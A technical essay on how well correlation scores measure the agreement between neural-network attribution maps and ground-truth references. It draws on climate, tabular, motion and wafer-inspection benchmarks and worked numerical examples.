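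Such a map can't agree with a signed reference, so the researchers compared it with two modified references, one with negative contributions set to zero and one with absolute values. They also reversed the sign of the correlation when the prediction was negative. Across the test maps, the correlations were systematically higher with absolute values, which confirms that the rule finds important cells whether they raised or lowered the output.

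With absolute values, the map with the mistaken Atlantic scored 0.58. LRP-z scored 0.82 on the same input, but against the signed reference, so the two scores measure different things. The 0.58 may be fair for a user who wants to know which regions mattered, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know whether a warm Atlantic raised or lowered the forecast.

### Is the method wrong, or the model?

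Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the same data. It explained only 65% of the variance, and its Input × Gradient attributions had a mean correlation of about 0.55 with the true contributions, instead of 0.8. Input × Gradient is exact for a linear model, because each cell contributes its slope times its value. The low score therefore came from the regression, which had learned the wrong function.

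Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.8 on the network. On the benchmark's true function, they would correlate perfectly with the contributions, apart from small numerical errors, so the missing 0.2 comes from the difference between the network and the function. For example, if a cell's function has a slope of 1 up to a value of 1 and a slope of 3 after that, its contribution at a value of 2 is 1 + 3 = 4. Occlusion-1 gives 4, and so does Integrated Gradients, because the average slope is 2. Input × Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6.

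When inputs are correlated, a network with 99% accuracy can easily have attributions that are far from the true ones. Suppose the true output is 3x₁ + x₂ and a network learns 2x₁ + 2x₂ instead. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and equally variable, the network accounts for 80% of the variance, and a researcher would notice that something was wrong. If their correlation is 0.95, it accounts for 99.4%, and a researcher could hardly tell from its predictions that it had shifted credit from x₁ to x₂.

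### What happens as inputs become more correlated?

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested how much this matters. They kept the additive design, with 460 ocean cells, and created nine datasets with increasingly strong correlations between cells. To strengthen the correlations, they mixed the observed correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which pushes all cells towards warming and cooling together. For each dataset, they trained networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 samples, repeating each run ten times from different random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

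The main methods were Input × Gradient and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, but dropped it because its maps showed almost no agreement with the true contributions. For each network, they explained 100 inputs not used in its training, giving 1,000 scores per method for every combination of correlation strength and sample size.

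The mean score did not fall as the correlations grew, although the researchers had expected it to. In the networks with only 1,000 training samples, it even rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier to learn. But the spread of the scores widened, sharply from the sixth correlation strength onwards. Typical maps matched the true contributions better than before, but more maps matched them poorly. With a million training samples, the scores were high and close together at every strength.

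Krell and colleagues explain the wider spread by differences between the networks. When many cells carry similar information, networks can solve the same task with different functions, so an accurate attribution method will give different maps for them. Another possible explanation is that correlated inputs make the attribution methods less accurate.

The effect of sample size is the best evidence for their view. If correlated inputs directly caused the methods to err, they should do so even in a network trained on a million samples. The additive form of the true function also supports the view. If the methods were applied to that function itself, SHAP with a zero baseline would return the exact contributions however strongly the cells were correlated, and the error of Input × Gradient in a cell would depend only on that cell's value. Any error that correlation adds must therefore enter through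 the network. The methods may still contribute to it, because a network trained on little data may contain interactions between cells that the true function lacks, and a method may handle those badly.

The evidence from faithfulness tests is weaker. In one of them, a version of the random-removal test described earlier, the researchers set 50 cells to zero at a time, and the scores stayed roughly level as the inputs became more correlated. But zeroing 50 cells in a map where all cells move together creates an input unlike anything in the training data. A level trend is also weak evidence about the spread of scores, since the mean agreement with the true contributions stayed level too while the number of poor maps grew.

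Krell and colleagues also applied SHAP to square blocks of cells and compared the result with the sum of the single-cell SHAP values in each block. Both sets of block values agreed better with the true contributions than the single-cell values did, and their scores were nearly identical. They reason that grouping the cells would have changed the result if correlations had distorted the SHAP values. However, the test could hardly have failed, because when a function consists of terms that involve one or two cells each, the Shapley values of the cells in a block always add up to the Shapley value of the block, whatever the correlations. The match is mainly evidence that the networks had few complicated interactions.

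The wider spread could also have a purely statistical explanation, which Krell and colleagues don't test. A correlation of about 0.8 should vary from one input to the next by only about 0.02 if 460 cells vary independently, but by about 0.12 if the cells move together in what amounts to ten groups. Stronger correlations between cells could therefore spread out the scores around the same mean, even if neither the networks nor the methods got any worse. This explanation would also fit the narrow spread with a million samples, because correlations close to 1 vary less.

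The networks did learn different functions. Input × Gradient involves no randomness, so if ten networks give ten different maps for one input, their slopes must differ. It is less certain whether the slopes differed more as the inputs became more correlated, and by enough to explain the spread. The paper also cautions that its tests covered only additive functions and one type of network. In an earlier study of a network that forecasts fog, Krell found that attributions changed greatly with the size of the blocks.

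Where the ten networks' maps agreed with each other, they also tended to agree with the true contributions, so a researcher without ground truth can retrain a network several times and treat disagreement between the maps as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are correct, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

### Testing a method without a trained model

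Another way to separate the two kinds of error is to test the method without training a model. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, presents a method for tabular data that splits a feature's effect into what it does alone and what it does in combination with other features. Oh first applied it directly to the functions that generated the data. It found every interaction and no false ones, and its values correlated at 0.99 with the exact interactions. On models fitted to the data, 86% to 91% of the feature pairs it ranked highest for a single prediction were true interactions, compared with 91% to 95% for specialised methods. Since the method was nearly perfect on the true functions, a basic flaw in it is unlikely, and at least some of the errors on fitted models probably come from what those models learned.

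*XAI-Units* (2025) is stricter, arguing that researchers can trust true attributions from synthetic data only when they pair them with handcrafted models, because many models can fit the same data. By that standard, the score of 0.8 on the sea-temperature network doesn't measure how well any attribution method works.

This goes too far as a general rule, because methods can fail on trained networks in ways that simple functions don't reveal. For example, the sign problem of LRP disappeared when Mamalakis and colleagues explained a linear model. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, classifiers built from written rules also exclude methods that use the inner workings of a network, and can test only those that look at inputs and outputs. Scores on a known function and on a trained network are more informative together than either is alone.

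### Tabular data

The same difficulty affects the tabular benchmark by Katakam. In its linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of the five relevant features. The sparse task also has five relevant features but uses sines, squares and one product, while the interaction task is mostly made of products of six features. The mean Spearman correlations with the true attributions were:

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
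|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

LIME's results are easy to understand, because a local linear model works well if the task is linear and badly if it consists of products. The scores of Input × Gradient are more surprising, because Katakam calculates the true attributions in the same way, as slope times value, but on the true score function instead of the network. Input × Gradient would get a perfect score on that function, so its scores of 0.40 to 0.52 measure how far the network's slopes are from the true ones.

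There are at least two reasons for that distance. First, in the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks reproduced all of their training labels, including those that random noise had made wrong, but only about 85% of the test labels, so they had memorised some of the noise. Second, training doesn't fix the score of a single class. Adding the same irrelevant feature to all three class scores changes no prediction, but it changes the slopes and therefore the attributions.

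AGOP-IxG, which Katakam proposes, does better by multiplying the slopes by a matrix calculated from the network's slopes over the whole training set. This suppresses directions that matter only in occasional cases. In the sparse task, AGOP-IxG placed 24% of its attribution on irrelevant features, compared with 46% for Input × Gradient. That is an improvement if the user wants to learn about the data. But if the network relies on some of the irrelevant features, a map that hides them is less faithful to the network, even though it gets a higher correlation on this benchmark.

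Katakam scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, because a wrong prediction may be based on features other than the true ones. This is sensible but removes only part of the problem, since a network can also classify a case correctly using the wrong features.

### Exact Shapley values as the reference

When a benchmark calculates exact Shapley values for the trained model, the model's mistakes don't count against the attribution methods. Liu and colleagues did this with a network trained on a nonlinear additive function in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The Pearson correlation with the exact values was 0.93 for SHAPR, 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and about 0 for random weights. For a decision tree on a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset, the correlation was 0.95 for SHAPR, 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME.

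SHAP's lower score than SHAPR in this benchmark may partly reflect a difference in definitions rather than lower accuracy. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that takes correlations between features into account, and the benchmark's "true to the data" reference does the same, whereas SHAP follows the "true to the model" definition.

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) compared attribution maps with two kinds of Shapley value, one of which ignores correlations between inputs. They generated five synthetic datasets that imitate the movement of 5 or 17 body joints, trained up to three types of classifier on each, and calculated both kinds of Shapley value for every classifier. They report one minus the Pearson correlation, but the figures here are the correlations. One of their methods fills in missing parts of a sequence with zeros, which is exactly right for the definition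 that ignores correlations. When they attributed predictions to windows of time in the simplest dataset, this method scored 1.00 against that definition and 0.75 against the other. In the most complex dataset, with 68 combinations of joint and time window, it was still almost exact by the definition that ignores correlations but scored only 0.28 by the other, and both scores are correct because the definitions differ.

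Papillon and colleagues pair the correlation with the mean absolute error, because correlation doesn't measure whether the attributions have the right size. In one dataset with periodic, walking-like movement, the method TimeSHAP had a correlation of 0.57 and an error of 0.168. Against the same reference, WindowSHAP-D, a variant of another method, had a much lower correlation of 0.14 but a smaller error of 0.111. TimeSHAP was better at showing which time windows mattered more than others, while WindowSHAP-D was closer to the actual values. The results differed a lot between classifiers, so this example shows that the two scores can favor different methods but doesn't firmly rank them.

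A reference with an exact definition can still contain errors. Papillon and colleagues could evaluate every possible group when there were up to 12 parts, but had to sample groups when there were 68. For a dataset modelled on a human skeleton, two independent calculations of the reference, each from 8,192 groups, had a correlation of only 0.88. With 32,768 groups, the correlation was 0.97. Differences of one or two hundredths between methods are therefore not meaningful at this level of detail.

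Chance can also lower a method's score. One method in the comparison filled in missing parts from the true distribution of the data, but it averaged only five random draws each time. It scored 0.79 for time windows in the simplest dataset, while a method that learned the distribution scored 0.88, possibly because its draws varied less.

### Why the order of columns doesn't matter

In a table with columns for age, income and debt, the order of the columns carries no information, so Pearson and Spearman correlation lose nothing by ignoring it. If a method attributes a prediction to income instead of debt, it has identified the wrong feature, and the distance between the two columns is irrelevant. Two columns can still be close in meaning, such as income before and after tax, but that closeness depends on what they measure, not on their position.

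Each cell in an image or sea-temperature map has a fixed place, which correlation ignores. Shuffling the cells of an attribution map and its reference in the same way would destroy every shape in both maps but leave their correlation unchanged. Motion data have less of this structure, but their time windows have an order and their joints have neighbours. If the knee should get the credit, giving it to the ankle is closer to the truth than giving it to the wrist, but correlation treats both as errors in unrelated cells.

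## When does the score misstate how well the values agree?

A correlation can misstate how well the values agree even in a table, where position doesn't matter. Every formula ignores something about the values, which is sometimes what the researcher wants but can also hide an error.

### Scale and offset

Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant added to every cell, because it subtracts each map's mean. Suppose four cells of a 10 × 10 grid each contribute 1 to the output and the other 96 contribute nothing. A method that gives the four cells a 2 and every other cell a 1 has a correlation of 1 with the ground truth. But the four cells receive only 7.7% of the total attribution (8 of 104), when they should receive all of it. If the attributions are supposed to sum to the output, their total should be 4, not 104.

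In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) warned doctors that two sets of measurements can correlate strongly without agreeing. For example, skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat. If one doctor records the reading and another records half of it, their numbers correlate perfectly, but one is always twice the other. In the paper's main example, two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out had a correlation of 0.94, yet one could easily read almost 80 litres per minute above or below the other, which is too much for clinical use.

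Bland and Altman recommend calculating the mean of the differences instead, along with the range within two standard deviations of it. In the grid, every difference is exactly 1, so the offset is obvious. This only works if both maps have the same units, and attribution maps often don't.

Ignoring scale is an advantage when units differ. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on 1,000 images, takes the absolute values of each map and stretches them to run from 0 to 1, because the methods' outputs differ so much in size. Stretching doesn't change a Pearson correlation, although taking absolute values does. But stretching can remove an offset that would otherwise affect other scores. In the grid, it would turn the 2s into 1s and the 1s into 0s, and the share on the true cells would return to 100%.

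The size of the attributions can also depend on how finely a researcher divides the input. Papillon and colleagues divided the same movement into as few as four time windows or as many as 68 combinations of joint and window. They compared correlations across these divisions but not mean absolute errors, because the errors scale with the number of parts.

Pearson correlation also treats misses and false alarms alike, as Bylinskii and colleagues point out. On the same grid, a map that marks only two of the four true cells scores 0.70, and a map that marks all four plus four background cells scores 0.69. The scores are nearly equal, but a doctor who must not miss a tumour would much prefer the second map.

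### A few large values

The correlation also depends on the range of the true values. For the breathing meters, Bland and Altman found correlations of 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above, but 0.94 for everyone together. They argue that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both groups than in everyone combined.

Attribution maps are an extreme case of this, because most cells contribute little and a few contribute a lot. Suppose three cells contributed 3, 4 and 5, and a method gives them 5, 4 and 3. The correlation across these three cells is −1. Adding 97 background cells that are 0 in both maps raises it to 0.92. That score is fair if the user only wants to separate the important cells from the background, but very misleading if the user wants to know which of the three mattered most.

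The cell with the largest contribution can determine the score by itself. Suppose that in a grid of 100 cells, one contributed 10, nine contributed 1 each and the other 90 contributed nothing. One attribution map highlights only the cell that contributed 10, and another highlights only the nine that contributed 1 each.

| Attribution map | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cell only | 0.96 | 0.33 |
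| Nine smaller cells only | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The two correlations rank the maps in opposite order. Pearson in effect weights each cell by the square of its value, so the largest cell gets 92% of the weight (100 out of 109), although it contributed only 53% of the total (10 out of 19). Someone who wants to know the main reason for a prediction may accept this, but a scientist looking for every region that influences a forecast should not.

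A single large error can also strongly affect the Pearson correlation. If a map matches the first grid, which has four true cells of value 1, except that it gives one background cell a value of 10, its Pearson correlation falls from 1 to 0.17. Its AUC is still 0.99, because each true cell ranks above 95 of the 96 background cells. Recalculating a surprisingly high or low Pearson correlation without the largest cell shows how much the score depends on that cell.

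### The order of cells that barely matter

Rank correlation prevents a single cell from dominating the score, but it gives the order of the unimportant cells as much weight as the order of the important ones. If 10 of 100 cells are important and there are no ties, 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs of cells (81%) contain two unimportant cells, and only 45 contain two important ones.

| Attribution map | Kendall | Spearman |
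|---|---|---|
| Ten important cells in the right order at the top, the other 90 in random order | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Ten important cells at the top but in reverse order, the other 90 in the right order | 0.98 | 0.998 |

For almost any purpose the first map is better, since nobody needs to know which of two negligible cells is more negligible.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) uses this weakness to argue for Pearson. In its example, two methods explain why a classifier considers the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive. One method gives the first six words values that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and the other gives values that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. The methods agree that "great" matters by far the most, giving it 1.00 and 0.80, but their Kendall correlation is −0.43, while their Pearson correlation is 0.99.

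The example also shows that a Pearson correlation can depend almost entirely on one word. The correlation is 0.99 because the values agree about "great", even though they disagree completely about the other six words. Without "great", it would be −1.

Jukić and colleagues also compared attribution methods with each other on real text and found that Pearson was consistently higher than Kendall. They interpret this as a sign that Kendall penalizes trivial differences. But much of the gap comes from a difference in scale. For normally distributed values, Kendall equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 on one of the models in a task that separates subjective from objective film snippets. For that value, the formula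 gives a Kendall correlation of 0.44, and the actual value was 0.43. On long film reviews, Pearson was 0.60 and Kendall only 0.28, well below the predicted 0.41. This shortfall fits their interpretation better, since a long review contains many unimportant words.

Krell and colleagues prefer Pearson too. In a faithfulness test, separate from their comparison with the true contributions, they noticed that Gradient and Input × Gradient were almost indistinguishable by Spearman but differed substantially by Pearson. The test replaces one cell at a time with five typical values and correlates the size of the cell's attribution with the mean change in the output. They argue that Spearman can be high for a map of something related to attribution, such as sensitivity. They also want a cell with double the attribution to have about double the contribution, which a rank correlation can't measure.

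But the test may also be part of the problem. It ignores the signs of the attributions, which accounted for much of the difference between the two methods in the sea-temperature benchmark. It may also reward sensitivity directly. Suppose a cell in a linear model is at its normal value of 0, so it contributes nothing. Replacing it with 0, ±0.5 and ±1 standard deviations changes the output by an average of 0.6 times the slope, if the changes are averaged without their signs. Some of Gradient's high score would then reflect real agreement with the test's values, whichever correlation was used.

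The choice between Pearson and Spearman matters less when the values have already been averaged. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) combines the ranks of each image region over a whole dataset and compares the results. Both scores showed similar trends, but Pearson was slightly more stable when regions were nearly tied, probably because Spearman ranks the combined values again, which would turn 10.1, 10.2 and 50 into 1, 2 and 3.

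Spearman is still the better choice if only the order of a method's values is meaningful, because it isn't affected when the method compresses or exaggerates large values. For the same reason, it doesn't detect compression. If three cells contributed 1, 2 and 10 and a method gives them 8, 9 and 10, the Spearman correlation is 1, although the top cell's share of the total has dropped from 77% to 37%.

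### Why Spearman is low against a mask

A perfect attribution map can have a low Spearman correlation with a mask. The mask has only two ranks, while an attribution map without ties has a different rank for every cell, so the pairs of ranks can't lie on a straight line.

Suppose the mask marks a share p of the n cells. Replacing its two ranks with 1 and 0 doesn't change the correlation, and its standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)). The attribution ranks run from 1 to n, with a standard deviation of about n/√12. If R₁ is the mean attribution rank of the marked cells and R₀ that of the unmarked cells, the covariance is p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀). Dividing it by both standard deviations gives

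Spearman = √(12p(1 − p)) × (R₁ − R₀) / n

The gap between the mean ranks follows from the AUC. If all marked cells rank at the top, the AUC is 1 and the gap is n/2. Each time a marked cell swaps places with the unmarked cell just below it, the gap and the AUC both fall by a fixed amount, and when the AUC reaches ½ the gap is zero. The gap is therefore n × (AUC − ½), and

Spearman = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2·AUC − 1)

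With a mask that covers 4% of the image, a perfect ranking scores only √(3 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 0.34. Even with a mask that covers half the image, the highest possible score is 0.87.

Ties in the attribution map raise this ceiling. In the extreme case, a map identical to the mask has a Spearman correlation of 1. If a share z of the cells all have the same value and the rest are untied, the right-hand side of the formula must be divided by about √(1 − z³). This raises the ceiling by 7% if half the map is exactly zero, and nearly doubles it if 90% is zero.

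For a single mask without ties in the attributions, Spearman and AUC always rank maps the same way, so Spearman's ceiling doesn't affect which map scores higher. The ceiling becomes a problem when researchers average over masks of different sizes or judge a score by its distance from 1. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.20 with a 4% mask and 0.45 with a 25% mask.

One solution is to report the AUC itself. Another is to report the coefficient of predictive ability, which *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* proposes. This coefficient uses only pairs of cells whose reference values differ, and it gives more weight to pairs that are more levels apart. For a mask it equals the AUC, and without ties it equals (Spearman + 1)/2, so it suits references that are partly graded and partly tied. In Katakam's linear task, a method that ranks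 the five relevant features correctly above all the noise features would score 1 instead of being capped at 0.76.

### Reading the wafer-inspection scores

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared heatmaps with masks in this way. Their images show silicon wafers on which each chip has passed or failed a test, and neural networks sort the patterns of failed chips into nine classes. For 594 heatmaps per network, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation with a mask of the failed chips:

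| Network | Attribution method | Mean Spearman | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.318 | 0.209 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.042 | 0.105 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.015 | 0.126 |

(Attention Rollout traces how a transformer passes information between patches of the image.)

Whether a score of 0.318 is weak depends on how many chips failed. The share of failed chips varies greatly between classes, from local clusters and thin scratches to nearly the whole wafer, but Jia and colleagues report one average across all classes. The table below shows what the scores would mean if every mask covered the same share of the image and the heatmaps had no ties.

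| Share of cells in the mask | Highest possible Spearman | AUC for a Spearman of 0.318 | AUC for a Spearman of 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | Impossible | 0.61 |
| 4% | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The ViT heatmaps could therefore be nearly perfect or only fair, while the ResNet heatmaps are poor in every row.

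Ties make little difference here. Attention Rollout gives one value to each 4 × 4 block of pixels, but groups of 16 among 4,096 pixels have almost no effect on the ceiling. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can create large ties, but these would raise the ceiling for the three weaker networks, so they can't explain the low scores. The size of the masks can't explain the gap between the networks either, because each was tested on the same number of images per class. Low resolution may explain part of that gap, because Swin-Tiny's heatmaps are enlarged from a 2 × 2 grid, which is too coarse to follow a scratch.

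Jia and colleagues call the ResNet and DenseNet averages statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they seem to confuse the spread between images with the uncertainty of the average. For ResNet, even the 198 images tested per training run would give a standard error of about 0.007 if they were independent. The average is five times as large, so the agreement is probably real, though too weak to be useful.

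### Averages and blank maps

An average correlation of 0.8 can come from 100 maps that all scored 0.8, or from 90 perfect maps and ten that are perfect except that every sign is reversed, since (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. Krell and colleagues show the full distribution of their scores as well as summary statistics, because a network that is accurate overall can still predict some cases badly.

Averages can also hide which method is usually better. If method A beats method B by 0.02 in nine cases out of ten and loses by 0.5 in the tenth, B has the higher average. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) suggests checking for this by ranking the methods separately on each image and measuring how well the rankings agree with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. An average is reasonable for choosing a default method for thousands of routine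 cases, but someone who has to rely on a single explanation needs to know how bad the worst ones are and whether there is any way to recognise them.

Pearson and Spearman correlations are undefined when a map has the same value everywhere, because its standard deviation is zero and the formulas divide zero by zero. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes returned a map of zeros, mostly for defect-free wafers. They don't say how they scored these maps, but the choice makes little difference because their average scores are already close to zero.

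In other studies, the treatment of blank maps could decide the result. Suppose a method scores 0.8 in 60 cases and returns a blank map in 40. Its average is 0.8 if the researcher drops the blank maps and 0.48 if they count as 0. Dropping them rewards a method for failing completely instead of partly, so a paper should report how many maps were blank and how it handled them.

A nearly constant reference causes a similar problem that is harder to notice, because the formula still gives a number. If four time windows have true attributions of 0.25, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25, and a method gives them 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the correlation is exactly 0, although no value is off by more than 0.01. Papillon and colleagues encountered this in their two datasets with periodic movement, where every time window carries much the same information. In one of them, the method that learned the distribution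 of the data had a correlation of only 0.13 for time windows but 0.78 for joints. They excluded the time-window results for these datasets when choosing the best method. The comparison of TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP-D described earlier came from the other periodic dataset, so the mean absolute error is probably the more meaningful of its two scores.

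## What does correlation miss about position?

Correlation compares two maps cell by cell, so putting attribution in the wrong cells lowers the score. But the score does not depend on which cells are neighbours, how far apart they are or what shapes the high values form. Rearranging the cells of both maps in the same way therefore leaves the correlation unchanged.

The proof takes two lines. If σ is any rearrangement, then

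Σ(a_σ(i) − ā)(b_σ(i) − b̄) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

because both sums contain the same products in a different order. The means and the two sums of squares in the denominator stay the same for the same reason, so r does too.

Rearranging only one map also preserves the means and sums of squares, but it changes which values are paired. In the five-cell example used to introduce the formulas, reversing the order of both maps leaves the correlation at 0.79, whereas reversing only the attribution map changes it to −0.71.

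Squared error, cosine similarity, SIM, Kullback-Leibler divergence and AUC have the same property, because they too use only the pairs of values.

In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) list the assumptions engineers make when they judge an image by its squared error. The first is that the positions of the pixels don't matter. To demonstrate this, they sorted the pixels of a photograph by brightness and reordered a noisy copy in the same way. The squared error between the two stayed the same, although the noise looked much worse after sorting. They were concerned with how images look to people, which isn't the purpose of an attribution map, but correlation is also unchanged when both maps are reordered in the same way.

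Geographers also know this problem. In *Developing a bivariate spatial association measure*, Lee (2001) proposed a new statistic because Pearson correlation doesn't reflect how values are distributed in space. In *Correlation and Spatial Autocorrelation*, Lee (2017) points out that the n cells of two maps can be rearranged in n! ways without changing the correlation, as long as both maps are rearranged in the same way. For the five cells, that gives 120 pairs of maps with a score of 0.79.

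### Near misses and far misses

Suppose the four true cells form a 2 × 2 block in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 grid, and the attribution map matches the reference except that the block has moved.

| Position of the copy | True cells found | Pearson | Cosine and SIM | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the true block | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One column to the right | 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
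| One column right and one row down | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Two columns to the right | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Opposite corner | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

After two columns the copy still touches the true block, but it scores the same as a copy in the opposite corner. (Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for all four displaced copies, unless the program adds a constant.)

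The last two rows must be equal for the reason given in the proof. The near miss is the copy two columns to the right. Swapping its four cells with the four in the opposite corner, in both the attribution map and the reference, turns the near miss into the far miss. The reference doesn't change, because it is 0 in all eight cells. Any score that stays the same when both maps are rearranged in the same way must therefore be equal for the near miss and the far miss.

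For two masks that mark equally many cells, the correlation depends only on the share h of true cells that the attribution map finds and the share p of the grid that each mask covers:

r = (h − p) / (1 − p)

Distance affects the score only through h, so the score falls as the copy moves away and stops falling once the two no longer overlap. *How Bivariate Spatial Association (Lee's L) works*, by the mapping-software company Esri, gives an example using a hexagon made of 54 triangles. Moving a pattern one triangle to the right lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.17, and moving it to the other side of the hexagon lowers it to −0.50. The formula gives −0.50 for any two patterns that each cover a third of the area and don't overlap, so the second drop reflects the loss of overlap rather than the distance itself.

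Weather forecasting has a close equivalent of the displaced block. In *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues compared artificial rain forecasts with an elliptical area of observed rain. One forecast had the right shape and touched the observed area, and another had the same shape but was about 800 km away. Both had a correlation of −0.024 and a root mean squared error of 3.5 mm. A third forecast was about eight times too large and overlapped the observed rain. It had the highest correlation of all, 0.203, even though 89% of the area where it predicted rain stayed dry.

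The same thing can happen with attribution maps. On the 10 × 10 grid, a map that marks a 6 × 6 square around the true block has a correlation of 0.27 with the ground truth. The square covers more than a third of the grid, but the map still scores higher than one that marks a perfectly shaped block two columns away.

How much a small shift lowers the correlation also depends on the size of the feature. Moving a single true cell by one column lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.01. For a 4 × 4 block, the same shift lowers it only to 0.70, and a shift of two columns lowers it to 0.40. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives a similar result for wave-shaped weather patterns. The error of a shifted wave is proportional to 1 − cos(ℓ × Δθ), where ℓ is the number of waves around the globe and Δθ is the shift as an angle. The cosine is also the correlation between the wave and its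 shifted copy. A shift of 50 km leaves a correlation of 0.999 for a planetary wave (ℓ = 5) but almost 0 for a storm system (ℓ = 200). By the formula, the storm's error is about 1,300 times larger. The paper gives 1,600, using an approximation for small shifts.

If a pattern repeats, a larger shift can score better than a smaller one. Suppose the columns of the reference alternate between +1 and −1. An attribution map shifted by one column has a correlation of −1, while one shifted by two columns has a correlation of 1 (if the columns pushed off one edge reappear at the other). Signed maps with fine stripes are especially hard to judge by correlation, because a small shift can get the same score as reversing every sign.

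### The double penalty

A displaced block is one mistake but counts as two errors, because attribution is missing from the true cells and appears in cells that should have none. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, explain that a forecast that puts heavy rain slightly off its true location has twice the mean absolute error of a forecast with no rain. In the grid, the displaced block has a mean squared error of 0.08, while a blank map has 0.04.

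Pearson correlation has the same problem, but it takes a short calculation to see it. Subtract each map's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Each map then has a mean square of 1, and the mean product of the two maps is r, so the mean squared difference between them is

1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Correlation is therefore a form of squared error. For the displaced block, the missed cells and the wrongly marked cells contribute equally to that error. A map that marks only two of the four true cells scores 0.70, as shown earlier. The copy that is off by one column also marks two true cells, but it scores only 0.48 because it marks two cells next to the block as well.

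Gilleland (2024) lists correlation and root mean squared error among the scores that made detailed weather models look worse than coarse ones. A detailed model predicts small, sharp features and often puts them slightly in the wrong place. A coarse model leaves them out or smears them, so these scores penalize it less.

The double penalty can also affect the forecasts themselves if a model is trained to minimise squared error. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) show this with a single variable in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. If the truth has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast's correlation with it is ρ, squared error is smallest when the forecast has a standard deviation of ρ. The less predictable a feature is, the fainter it must be in the forecast to minimise squared error. After they changed the training objective of GraphCast, an AI weather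 model, the smallest scale it represented realistically fell from 1,250 km to 160 km.

Fading a whole map doesn't change its correlation with the ground truth, but blurring can raise it. Suppose a reference has a broad pattern and fine detail with equal variance, and a method gets the broad pattern right but misplaces the detail so badly that it is uncorrelated with the detail in the reference. The correlation between the two maps is 0.50. If the method leaves out the detail, the correlation rises to 0.71.

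Correlation can also favor a map that marks several possible positions over one that marks a single position. Suppose a method can't distinguish between a true block in the corner and one two columns to the right, and both are equally likely. A map that marks only one place scores either 1 or −0.04, which averages 0.48, while a map that marks both always scores 0.69. Marking both may well be the right way to represent the uncertainty. But in a ranking by correlation, a vague map can place above a sharp one whose only fault is a small displacement.

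### Shapes and surplus cells

Correlation doesn't measure shape for the same reason it doesn't measure distance. Suppose the true cells now form a 4 × 4 block, still on a 10 × 10 grid.

| Attribution map | Pearson |
|---|---|
| Left half of the block (8 cells) | 0.68 |
| Every second cell of the block, as on a checkerboard (8 cells) | 0.68 |
| Whole block plus four cells beside it | 0.87 |
| Whole block plus four cells in a far corner | 0.87 |

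A viewer would draw different conclusions from the first two maps. The left-half map suggests that the model did not use the right side of the object. The checkerboard extends across the whole object, and slight blurring would make it look almost like the reference, so its gaps may come more from the attribution method than from the model.

The position of the surplus cells matters even more. Four cells beside the block may only mean that the map is a little too wide, but four in a far corner could mean that the model relies on something unrelated to the object, such as the small cross on the X-rays described by Domeniconi and colleagues. The score is 0.87 in both cases, although a doctor would want to know about the second immediately.

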